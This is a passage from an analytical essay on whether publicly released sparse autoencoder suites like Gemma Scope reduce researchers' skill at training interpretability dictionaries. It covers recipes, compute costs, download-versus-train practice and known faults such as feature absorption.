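It isn't clear that removing high-frequency latents improves an SAE. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, an earlier write-up of this kind of penalty, objected that these latents might represent something the model uses on many tokens. Forcing them apart could make the SAE easier to interpret but less accurate. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives this objection some support. Most of the latents it examined came in pairs pointing in opposite directions,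 and SAEs trained from different random starting points found the same subspace, though not the same individual latents. That would be surprising if the latents were accidents of training. A trainer can learn to spot overactive latents from a guide, but whether to remove them is still an open research question.

### Deciding whether a run is good

At the end of a run, the trainer has the usual measures and a histogram of how often each latent activates. Bloom considered the histogram one of the most important things to get right when choosing settings. Together these measures show when a run has plainly failed, but they are less useful for distinguishing an adequate dictionary from a misleading one.

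Anthropic has the same difficulty. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that they had no gold-standard way to judge a run but found the training loss a useful proxy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such a proxy can be misleading. In its experiment on synthetic data with known features, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The result doesn't show that a better-scoring SAE would miss as much, since 71% is not especially high (Bloom reported more than 91% for each of his GPT-2 SAEs). But a trainer working on a real model has no list of correct features to check against.

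This limits what people can learn from practice. People get better at a task fastest when they can see whether they have succeeded, but someone who trains 50 SAEs sees only 50 sets of scores. They may become very good at improving the scores without becoming equally good at producing accurate dictionaries.

### What the Gemma Scope recipes leave out

Google DeepMind's two recipes for Gemma Scope are among the most detailed that any producer has published. The second builds on the first:

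| Setting | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵, after a 1,000-step warm-up | Same |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | Same |
| Batch size | 4,096 | Same |
| Sparsity penalty | Proportional to L0 | Quadratic, around a target L0 |
| Penalty warm-up | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Penalty on overactive latents | None | Yes; formula and weight not published |
| Matryoshka loss | No | Yes; group sizes not published |
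| SAEs for chat models | Trained on ordinary documents in chat format | Base-model SAEs, trained further on the chat model's own answers |

The 2024 recipe from Lieberum and colleagues is nearly complete. They give the optimiser settings, starting values and number of tokens, and explain how they prepared the data. They report λ for only a few SAEs, but a trainer would have to search for a suitable value on a new model anyway.

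The newer recipe has larger gaps. Its sparsity penalty pulls L0 toward a target, written L₀* below:

$$\lambda \, \frac{2}{L_0^{\ast}} \left( \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0 - L_0^{\ast} \right)^2$$

This is more convenient than the 2024 penalty, because the trainer can set a target L0 of 50 instead of trying values of λ until one produces it. Google DeepMind says the factor 2/L₀* makes the pressure roughly equal to that of the 2024 penalty when L0 is twice the target. But differentiating the formula at that point gives a pressure of 4λ, compared with λ for the older penalty. A factor of 1/(2L₀*) would make them equal. The formula may contain a misprint, or "roughly" may allow for a factor of four. Someone used to tuning λ would probably just adjust it, but a beginner might spend days looking for a bug in correct code.

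The Matryoshka loss is a bigger omission. It is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers instead. The trainer arranges the latents in nested groups, such as the first 4,096, the first 8,192 and all 16,384, and requires each group to reconstruct the activations without the remaining latents. The smallest group therefore has to learn general features that are useful on their own.

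SAELens warns against making the inner groups very narrow because this worsens feature hedging, in which a latent mixes related features because the SAE has too few latents to separate them. Yet the technical paper doesn't give the group sizes for Gemma Scope 2, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says only that the team used "a version of" the loss. Neither document gives a weight for the penalty on overactive latents. The team also fine-tuned a few dictionaries and published the formula for this, but not the value of its main setting.

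It is also unclear how the team trained the multi-layer networks. In an appendix to the technical paper, they describe experiments with BatchTopK and say the final release includes only JumpReLU SAEs. Later in the same appendix, they say they typically train multi-layer networks with BatchTopK and convert them to JumpReLU afterwards. Both statements could be true if the released networks are conversions, but a reader who wanted to train another cross-layer transcoder the same way would have to ask the team.

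Readers could answer these questions from the training code, but the team doesn't appear to have released it. The Google DeepMind landing page for Gemma Scope 2 links to a tutorial notebook on training JumpReLU SAEs and to Mishax, the tool the team used to read Gemma 3's activations, but not to the program that trained the suite. The page marks the notebook as new, but it has the same address as the training tutorial Google listed with the 2024 release. Unless the team has updated it, the notebook is older than the new recipe.

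The group sizes and penalty weights are numbers in a configuration file that Google DeepMind could publish quickly, so none of this looks like tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

### The dispute over Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs

Experienced trainers run their own evaluations when the documentation isn't enough, as the discussion after Bloom's release shows. Bloom had reported that GPT-2's prediction loss rose only from 3.3 to 3.33 when his layer 1 SAE replaced the model's real activations. Another researcher who trained SAEs loaded the same SAE, ran his own evaluation and got 5.95. At that loss, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token was about 0.3%, compared with 3.6% at the loss Bloom reported.

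The researcher thought the error was equally likely to be his or Bloom's. He first suspected that Bloom had included padding tokens, which would have made the loss look too low. Bloom replied that his data had little padding, and suggested that the researcher might have read activations from the wrong place in the model or used different text. Bloom put the chance of a simple bug at 80%. The researcher confirmed that he was reading the right activations, then switched to the dataset Bloom had used, and the loss for layer 1 got worse. A third researcher, Logan Riggs, had obtained results closer to Bloom's. Riggs had also prepared his text more as Bloom did, so padding and tokenisation (how a program divides text into tokens) again looked like possible causes.

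Bloom also tested the other researcher's SAEs, and they scored poorly. He thought the cause was how they handled a bias term, but his correction improved only some of them, and he soon withdrew the explanation.

Riggs found that the real cause was the length of the text. Bloom had trained and evaluated his SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while the other researcher had evaluated them on passages of any length. Beyond 128 tokens, the SAEs' performance fell sharply. When the other researcher limited his test to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's figures, so both sets of numbers had been correct. His own SAEs, for a different small model, didn't fail in the same way on longer text, and he could only guess why.

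The 128-token limit was easy to overlook. The researcher who ran the shuffling experiment had also used 128 tokens, and later explained that the setting was accidentally left over from early testing. It took three people who trained SAEs some effort to work out that longer passages make better SAEs but slow down training, which a newcomer can now read in one sentence of the SAELens guide.

A second problem emerged within a day of Bloom's post. He had named ghost gradients as one of the three changes that helped him most, but a reader noticed an error in his code for them. Bloom investigated and found that they hadn't been working as intended, though the SAEs were still quite good. He now thought the later layers had few dead latents simply because he had reduced the total number of latents. Bloom hadn't learned from training the SAEs himself which of his changes had improved them, and his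 scores hadn't revealed the bug, which the reader found because Bloom had published his code.

### What a newcomer can learn by reading

For an ordinary SAE, the written guides seem good enough. SAELens recommends BatchTopK as a modern design that is easy to train. It has no λ or bandwidth to tune, so some know-how from 2024 is now unnecessary even for people who do train SAEs. The configuration files that SAELens' developers encourage beginners to copy are also more complete than the published settings for Gemma Scope 2. At least one public course has exercises where students train SAEs, learn to read the metrics and study past runs.

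Others are trying to reduce the judgement involved even further. Nous Research has published a guide for AI agents that lists the checks to make, including L0, the recovered prediction loss and the proportion of dead latents. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a self-published collection, claims that its automatic controller removes the need to tune each layer by hand. No independent test appears to support that claim yet, but software can take over a task like adjusting λ until L0 reaches a target.

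The guides go out of date and contradict one another. The researcher who tested shuffling on a one-layer model ranked width first among five parts of the training recipe, followed by resampling, a gentle restart of the learning rate after each resampling, the learning rate itself and, with some doubt, shuffling. The researcher warned that many runs had stopped early, and that L0 and recovered loss don't measure whether latents are interpretable. The later Gemma Scope recipe has no resampling step, and SAELens now classes several once-popular designs as legacy.

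Stevens hasn't tried any of the extra loss terms for dead or overactive latents, so he gives no advice on them. He reports that Anthropic lowers the learning rate over the last 20% of a run, while OpenAI doesn't lower it. Since both companies have trained working SAEs, a beginner could probably copy either schedule. Many choices that seem to need expert judgement may have several acceptable answers.

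Practice seems to matter more when a result is wrong and several causes could explain it. Bloom and the other researchers had to think of possible explanations, decide which to test first and recognise that a partial improvement didn't prove a theory right. Google DeepMind had a similar problem when it joined the latents of single-layer SAEs into multi-layer networks. The team found that it was selecting latents from different layers that stood for almost the same concept, so it devised a procedure that chose a latent and then excluded the most similar ones in later layers. Other trainers can now copy that procedure, but apparently no solution had been published when the team ran into the problem.

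Even here, the evidence for a special training skill is limited. Any good machine-learning engineer changes one factor at a time and checks that two programs use the same inputs. Experienced SAE trainers also can't explain some problems. SAELens' developers often see SAEs train poorly in bfloat16, a lower-precision number format, and don't know why. Lieberum and colleagues found that finished SAEs work almost as well in bfloat16 as in higher precision. The most direct test would be to give the same faulty run to experienced trainers and to engineers who have only read the guides, but no one has done this.

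Someone who has only downloaded dictionaries could probably use the existing guides to train an ordinary SAE within days. The premise that people learn to train dictionaries mainly by training them is therefore too strong for ordinary SAEs. It is more plausible that people learn to diagnose unfamiliar faults and develop new designs that way.

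## Who trains dictionaries and who downloads them

A newcomer who could train an ordinary SAE within days may never do it, because downloading one takes minutes. The second premise is that releases stop people from training SAEs they would otherwise have trained. Testing this properly requires knowing what today's users would have done without the releases, and nobody seems to have collected that information. Training cost is a sensible place to start, since a release can't displace training that people couldn't have afforded anyway.

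### The cost of a suite and the cost of one dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power on Gemma Scope as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. These figures alone could make training dictionaries seem like work for large companies.

But nobody needs a whole suite to learn how to train. Lieberum and colleagues don't give the cost of a single SAE, so what follows is a rough estimate from the sizes they report. One of their smallest SAEs has 16,384 latents and reads vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma 2 2B. Its encoder and decoder together have 2 × 2,304 × 16,384 weights, or about 75.5 million. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For 4 billion tokens, that gives

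$$6 \times (75.5 \times 10^{6}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

The trainer also has to run the language model to get its activations. Gemma 2 2B actually has 2.6 billion parameters, and running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token:

$$2 \times (2.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

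This second figure is an upper limit, because the trainer can stop the model at the layer where the SAE sits. The total is at most about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the same rule of thumb, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens) took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². The suite therefore took roughly 2,800 times as many operations as the single SAE.

An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second would finish training the SAE in about 50 hours, which would cost $100 if the A100 rents for $2 an hour. A run on 500 million tokens, which is enough for some research, would take about six hours. A student could therefore fail at ten of these shorter runs in less than three days of computing time.

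Most of the computation used to train the suite went into its larger SAEs. One with a million latents has 64 times as many weights as the small one and was trained on four times as many tokens, so it took 256 times as much computation. Each SAE with 131,000 latents took less computation than that, but Gemma Scope has far more of them, at 126 places in Gemma 2 9B with several sparsity levels at each. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed one batch for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training one SAE on its 8 billion tokens takes just over a day.

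### Where a release could displace training

Running the language model accounts for up to 92% of the computation in the estimate for one SAE. But a single run gives activations for every layer, so a producer can use it to train dozens of dictionaries, with less computation for each than in the single-SAE estimate.

The same saving applies when a researcher wants a full set. Suppose she wants to trace circuits and needs a transcoder of the small size for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Training them side by side as the model ran would take about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, only three times as many as for one SAE. That is about six days on an A100 if every setting is right the first time, and five full attempts would take a month. Many university groups could do this, but few would choose to when they could download a set that Google has already evaluated, so this is probably where releases displace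 the most training.

Releasing large cross-layer transcoders, by contrast, takes little practice away from researchers, because few had the devices and code to train them anyway. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first layer writes to all 26 layers and a latent in the last writes only to its own, so the average is 13.5. The decoder therefore has 13.5 times as many weights as the decoders of 26 separate transcoders with the same latents. Google DeepMind needed special code to avoid computing with inactive latents, and had to split the decoder's weights across many devices.

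How researchers worked before suites existed also suggests what they would do without them. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, much of the existing work was on small models. Researchers who used SAEs on more modern models usually had them for the residual stream at only one layer. So some of today's downloads have probably replaced small training runs like those of Bloom and the researchers who checked his GPT-2 SAEs.

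Other users would have chosen a method that needs no dictionary, such as studying MLP neurons directly. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with downloaded SAEs on SAEBench, a set of quality tests developed by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. In one test, simple classifiers identified a property of a text from the latents or neurons active on it. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they were right 84.6% of the time with SAE latents and 82.7% with neurons. The differences were similarly small on most of the other tests. A researcher who had no SAE and didn't want to train one could have used neurons and lost little, at least by these measures.

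### What ten papers did

Ye and colleagues also show why downloading SAEs can be better than training them, even for people who can do both. They tested whether neurons were as interpretable as SAEs on every layer of five language models. If they had trained the SAEs themselves and found little difference, critics could have said that their SAEs were bad. Using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and SAELens made that objection harder to make.

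*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) presents a method for interpreting a latent from its weights, by comparing its directions with those that the language model uses for input and output tokens. The method needs no text or activations, so having to train SAEs first would have removed much of its advantage. Liu and Deng applied it to all 100 layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, apparently with released SAEs. In the Gemma models, latents tied to a coherent group of output tokens were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama, they were almost absent in the first layers and made up more than half of the latents by the last. Training a single SAE couldn't have revealed either pattern. It's hard to imagine two researchers training 100 SAEs to try out this method, so the releases probably made the project possible without displacing any training.

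Other teams downloaded some dictionaries and trained others. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found, across several model families, that many latents were close copies of single MLP neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half of all latent activity. To find out which latents were stable, Shabalin and Piotrowski also needed transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, and they appear to have trained these themselves. Between two such transcoders with about 32,000 latents each, about 9,800 latents had a close match, and about 7,600 of those were neuron copies.

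Producers are starting to cover even this reason for training. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained from extra random starting points, for one combination of width and sparsity at selected layers. Such additions are useful to researchers and make them a little less likely to have to train their own dictionaries.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested whether people who compress a model need to train new SAEs for it. They removed half the weights in the attention and MLP parts of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a common way to make models cheaper to run. They then trained new SAEs on the reduced models and compared them with downloaded SAEs made for the original models. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the downloaded SAE scored 0.852 for preserving the reduced model's predictions, while the new one scored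 0.824. They concluded that people who compress a model can usually skip the retraining.

Their comparison is less clean than they intended. They trained the new SAEs for Gemma on the Pile, a public dataset, because they believed Google had used it for Gemma Scope. But Lieberum and colleagues say they trained Gemma Scope on text like that used to train the first Gemma models, so some of the difference in scores may come from the text. These researchers had trained SAEs themselves and still misreported how the downloaded ones were made, so training experience doesn't guarantee familiarity with a particular release.

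Some researchers have to train their own dictionaries because they study training itself. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce feature absorption. During training they replaced a random 30% of the language model's input tokens with "..." so that words that usually occur together would appear together less often. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised a score for resistance to absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 at an L0 of 20, but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 at an L0 of 80. The team works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has not published a large suite. The team's SAEs had only 4,096 latents and trained on 500 million tokens.

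Xiao and Wilson (2026) had no suitable release to download for *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, which studies how SAEs change when their input activations are rescaled. A language model's last step amplifies some directions far more than others, so errors in those directions dominate the training loss. On synthetic data whose true features came from the unamplified space, removing this amplification before training raised the feature recovery score from 0.506 to 0.913. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features in the amplified space, removing the amplification made recovery worse. Some of these experiments needed very little computing power because they used only 2,048 data points.

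The table adds four papers from earlier sections.

| Paper | Dictionaries | How the team got them |
|---|---|---|
| *CE-Bench* | 93 SAEs | Downloaded |
| Ye and colleagues | SAEs for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2, among others | Downloaded |
| Liu and Deng | SAEs for 100 layers of three models | Apparently downloaded |
| Gupte and colleagues | SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, before and after compression | Both |
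| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 13 open transcoders, plus others of varying width | Apparently both |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | Public SAEs, plus some from its own training program | Both |
| *FaithfulSAE* | SAEs for several small models | Trained |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | SAEs for synthetic data, among others | Trained at least some |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | Trained |
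| Xiao and Wilson | SAEs on rescaled inputs | Trained |

These ten papers aren't a random sample, so they illustrate the range of practice but not how common each choice is. They suggest that researchers download dictionaries to study or compare existing latents, and train their own when their question depends on how a dictionary was made. If this holds more widely, releases leave researchers who work on better training methods with as much practice as before. Researchers who study what latents mean lose practice, but for them training would mostly have been a chore to finish before the work they wanted to do.

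"Trained" also covers very different amounts of skill. Narayanaswamy and colleagues took the batch size, learning rate and similar settings from an open-source library, dictionary_learning, to make their comparison fair. This was reasonable, but it means a team can write a paper about training SAEs without having to choose most of the settings. A paper that reports a training run is therefore weak evidence that its authors could fix one that went wrong.

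### What a larger survey can add

A proper count would need many more papers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and published a register that classifies each one. One label is for studies that use or compare an existing dictionary and make their main contribution elsewhere. This is close to a label for downloading, but no label obviously fits a study that trained an ordinary SAE along the way without proposing a new design. Each entry also has a field for the dictionary, so someone could probably go through all 138 and count how many studies trained their own. The survey doesn't appear to include such a count.

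Dictionary design was the main topic of 12 of the 53 studies from 2025 (23%) and 10 of the 66 from 2026 (15%). Designing a dictionary almost always involves training one, so the number of teams training dictionaries seems to have stayed about the same while their share of the field shrank.

However, studies of speech, images and other media rose from 1 to 11 over the same two years. Many of these teams presumably had to train their own dictionaries, because the main suites are for language models that process text. If they all did, the two groups together rose from 25% of studies in 2025 to 32% in 2026, which reverses the trend, so the figures are compatible with either dilution or its opposite. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that their yearly figures describe the studies they selected and don't measure growth in publications.

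Their practical advice is more relevant to what users would do without releases. They recommend that someone who already knows what she wants to detect start with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. To control a model's output, they suggest trying directions taken straight from the activations before training a dictionary. If researchers followed this advice and had no releases, they would write fewer SAE papers, in many cases because they had used a probe and never considered training an SAE.

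### Training because no release fits

General suites can't cover every specialised concept, because their SAEs learn mostly from broad collections of text in which such concepts are rare. Anthropic estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Google's widest SAEs have about a million latents.

One researcher in the MATS programme tried to get round this by collecting 1 million to 10 million tokens from textbooks on each of several school and university subjects. The researcher then compared three ways of finding latents for those subjects in an early Gemma model. Training a general SAE further on the textbooks recovered the model's performance well but hardly changed what the latents responded to. Training a small SAE from scratch on the textbooks recovered about as much performance. The third method trained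 a small SAE on the general SAE's errors, so it only had to learn what the general one had missed. It recovered slightly less performance but found rarer latents, and two people who rated samples without knowing their source judged them more specific to the subject.

This is a small experiment on one model, but it shows how a release can lead users to train SAEs as well as save them from having to. The third method starts from a good general SAE, which is now easy to download. The user then only has to do a short training run on at most 10 million tokens, 1/400 of the number used for the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. A user with an unusual subject therefore gets training practice that she might not have started if she had needed to build the general SAE first.

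Comparisons between training methods are another large gap. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench wanting to know how width, sparsity, training time and design each affect an SAE. Two published suites usually differ in several of these at once, as well as in the language model and the text, so researchers can't tell why one scores better. The team trained more than 200 SAEs so that it could vary one factor while holding the others constant. It found that the best configuration depended on the task.

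That is probably more deliberate practice in choosing settings than most producers of a single collection get. Others can also get practice by running SAEBench's tests on SAEs they have trained themselves. In the table, Narayanaswamy and colleagues and Gupte and colleagues used SAEBench, so they did not have to invent a way to score their runs.

Courses with exercises in training SAEs can also provide practice that research no longer requires. They are the most direct way to help researchers who would otherwise never learn the skill. But their effect depends on how many people finish them, and students mostly encounter problems that their teachers already understand.

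### Who publishes the suites

The producers range from large companies to individuals:

| Producer | Language models | What they released |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | SAEs and transcoders; multi-layer networks for Gemma 3 |
| Qwen Team at Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual-stream SAEs on every layer |
| Llama Scope team | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs, including some with about 32,000 latents |
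| Joseph Bloom | GPT-2 Small | 12 residual-stream SAEs |
| *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* | Gemma 4 E2B | A self-published collection of SAEs |

The list isn't complete. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, tested a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B published under the name mntss. They also describe the open transcoders for one Qwen model as weak, so having several producers doesn't guarantee users equally good choices.

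Google DeepMind is far ahead in scale. If Gemma Scope 2 contains every combination of width, sparsity and position that Google DeepMind lists, it has more than 7,500 single-layer SAEs and transcoders, not counting the extra ones at selected layers. It is also the only collection in the table with multi-layer networks. A large part of the field may therefore depend on one team for these networks.

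Judging by the contribution statement in Google DeepMind's technical paper, very few people did most of the training for the largest open suite, though the project also depended on much supporting work. Callum McDougall led the writing and most of the project. The team adapted its original training codebase, which Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma had mainly designed, with significant contributions from Arthur Conmy. Senthooran Rajamanoharan had developed the JumpReLU design.

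This is the clearest sign of concentration, and it matters more because Google DeepMind had already deprioritized SAE research when it released Gemma Scope 2. But the same statement also shows the skill spreading. The first Gemma Scope paper had ten authors. McDougall wasn't one of them, but he led the second suite and worked on it with five of them. Like the newcomers in Collins's laser study, he worked with people who had already built what he was trying to build. So a team can pass on the ability to produce a suite, at least while the people who made the last one are still around.

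The experts are also connected across organisations. Three of SAEBench's 14 authors, McDougall, Conmy and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Another three, Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges, appear in its acknowledgements for helping with demonstrations and tools on Neuronpedia. Bloom also helped develop SAELens. If one organisation stopped its work, people elsewhere would still know how to train dictionaries. But counting Gemma Scope 2, SAEBench, SAELens and Neuronpedia as four separate centres of expertise would overstate the number of experts.

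Outside this network, people can train SAEs with SAELens or dictionary_learning, and teams at Lawrence Livermore, Ohio State, Waterloo and Columbia have trained their own. Most of these projects were far smaller than a suite. Training a suite takes some additional knowledge about dictionaries, but also a lot of infrastructure. A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B can use more than a gibibyte of stored activations per second, so Lieberum and colleagues built servers that let many training runs share the same data and catch up after a crash. Engineers with no experience of SAEs know how to build such systems, but someone has to fund them.

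Releases therefore don't seem to be the reason so few groups train suites, since few could have trained one anyway. The second premise is more plausible for researchers who could train one small SAE, or a modest set, and now have no reason to. No source shows how many such researchers there are. Their loss of practice would matter less if the skill is easy to regain, and more if they now miss faults in the dictionaries they download.

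## Whether users can find and repair faults in dictionaries they did not train

A researcher who downloads a faulty dictionary must first notice the fault. She may then want to identify its cause, repair it, or improve the training method so that later dictionaries don't have the same fault. The third premise of the deskilling argument is that people without training know-how can't find or repair faults, but not all four tasks require that know-how. A user can notice a fault by testing when a latent is active, whereas repairing it usually means changing the weights, which takes a training run.

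Since 2024, researchers have closely studied several faults in SAEs they downloaded, trained themselves, or both. Their work gives some idea of what finding and repairing faults each require.

### A latent that misses cases it should cover

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it mostly in downloaded SAEs. They studied which letter a word starts with, which anyone can check. They took every residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and looked for the latent whose direction was most similar to the probe's.

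In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every such word and no others. But it was inactive on some S words that the probe classified correctly and the model could spell, including "short". Latent 1085 was active on "short" instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

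Zeroing latent 1085, the latent for "short", damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test. The latent had absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

Users can run these tests without training an SAE, but they have to look beyond the dashboard. A dashboard shows text on which a latent is active, and absorption appears only in text where the latent should be active but isn't.

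To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained tiny SAEs on synthetic data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all of them perfectly. They then made one feature occur only alongside another, just as "short" occurs only alongside "starts with S". The latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

Absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose the direction **s** stands for "starts with S", **t** stands for everything else about "short", and the activation for "short" is **s** + **t**. With one latent for each direction, the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly but incurs the sparsity penalty twice, so the loss is 2λ. If the latent for "short" has the direction **s** + **t** instead, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone, and the loss is λ. The general latent still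 works on other words that start with S, so the loss on those words does not rise.

A user who understands the loss could work this out on paper, without having trained an SAE. But training helped rule out other causes. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs of two other designs on small Qwen and Llama models and found absorption there too, so neither Gemma nor Google's choice of JumpReLU could be the only cause.

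Choosing a different SAE from the suite doesn't repair the fault, because every SAE in the study had some absorption. Wider and sparser SAEs had more. A user can work around one case by treating latent 1085 as another sign of "starts with S", or use the probe instead. Repairing the dictionary takes new training, and the trainer has to decide how much reconstruction accuracy to give up. When Narayanaswamy and colleagues masked half of the input tokens to Pythia-160M during training, the score for resistance to absorption rose from 86.1 to 89.6, but the share of variance explained fell from 72.2% to 69.5%. They chose to mask 30% after training SAEs at several rates.

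Users may not have to find and repair faults themselves. After outsiders documented absorption in released SAEs, Google DeepMind changed its method for the next suite, Gemma Scope 2, training it with a Matryoshka loss meant to reduce the problem. Gemma Scope 2 came out 15 months after the absorption paper.

These outsiders weren't typical users, however. They included Bloom, who had trained the GPT-2 SAEs, and Chanin, who helped write SAELens. Their study shows that someone can detect absorption with downloaded SAEs, but not that a person who had never trained an SAE would have thought to look for it.

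### An L0 that mixes features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low, and that this makes their latents mix several features together. A low L0 still looks like an advantage to users because it leaves fewer latents to interpret on each token.

The researchers began with synthetic data containing five features, each present in 40% of the examples, so an example contained two on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each picked up part of the first feature, even though they had started this SAE from the correct solution. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly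 include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

A simple case shows why training produces these mixtures. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per token. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur together on half the tokens, and (0, 1) occurs alone on the other half. A dictionary with those two directions has a squared error of 1 whenever both features are present, or 0.5 on average. Replacing (1, 0) with the direction halfway between them reduces the error to zero, but leaves the dictionary without a latent for (1, 0).

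The same thing happened in a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE with the wrong features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. A user who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal L0 would choose the one with the wrong features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a different check, which needs only the decoder's directions **d**:

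$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \right|$$

This is the average similarity between pairs of latents, ignoring sign. For the toy dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the three similarities are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the average is 0.47. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest when the latents mix features least. In the synthetic experiments, the average was lowest at the correct L0.

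The average similarity for a single SAE isn't very informative, because finding the minimum requires comparing SAEs with different L0s. The researchers therefore trained a series of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and another on Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the average similarity rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers that used a few latents worked best near the same L0. Many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. In its card for one Gemma Scope 2 model, Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

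It is too early to conclude that Google's advice is wrong. For one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their measure better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. The earlier absorption study also points to lower values. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, although results varied by letter. The best L0 may depend on the concept, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

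Further training at a higher L0 may not fully repair an SAE whose L0 was too low. In a synthetic experiment where the correct L0 was 11, researchers started one SAE at 20 and lowered it gradually, and it learned the correct features. They started another at 2 and raised it to 11, but it still had many incorrect features at the end. If the same holds for language models, a user who downloads an SAE with too low an L0 would need a new one.

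### Faults that only a comparison can show

Users can't find some faults by examining a single dictionary. One such fault is that the latents depend on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from different seeds and got different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two transcoders and found close matches for less than a third of the latents.

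A user who finds an interesting latent in a downloaded SAE therefore can't tell whether another training run would have produced it. A difference between runs may not always be a fault, since two different dictionaries may both describe an activation well, just as one latent or two could describe the toy vector (3.1, 3.9). But a user who treats the latents as the model's own list of concepts would be mistaken, and couldn't discover the mistake from one SAE.

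Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to transformers with random weights to test whether SAEs find structure that a language model has learned or structure that exists without training. In several settings, the overall scores were similar to those for trained models. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that such scores may therefore not distinguish learned computation from structure that was already there. To make this comparison, users need an SAE trained on a model with random weights, and none of the main suites includes one.

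*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead put the randomness inside the SAE. The researchers started with synthetic data containing 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and L0. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features.

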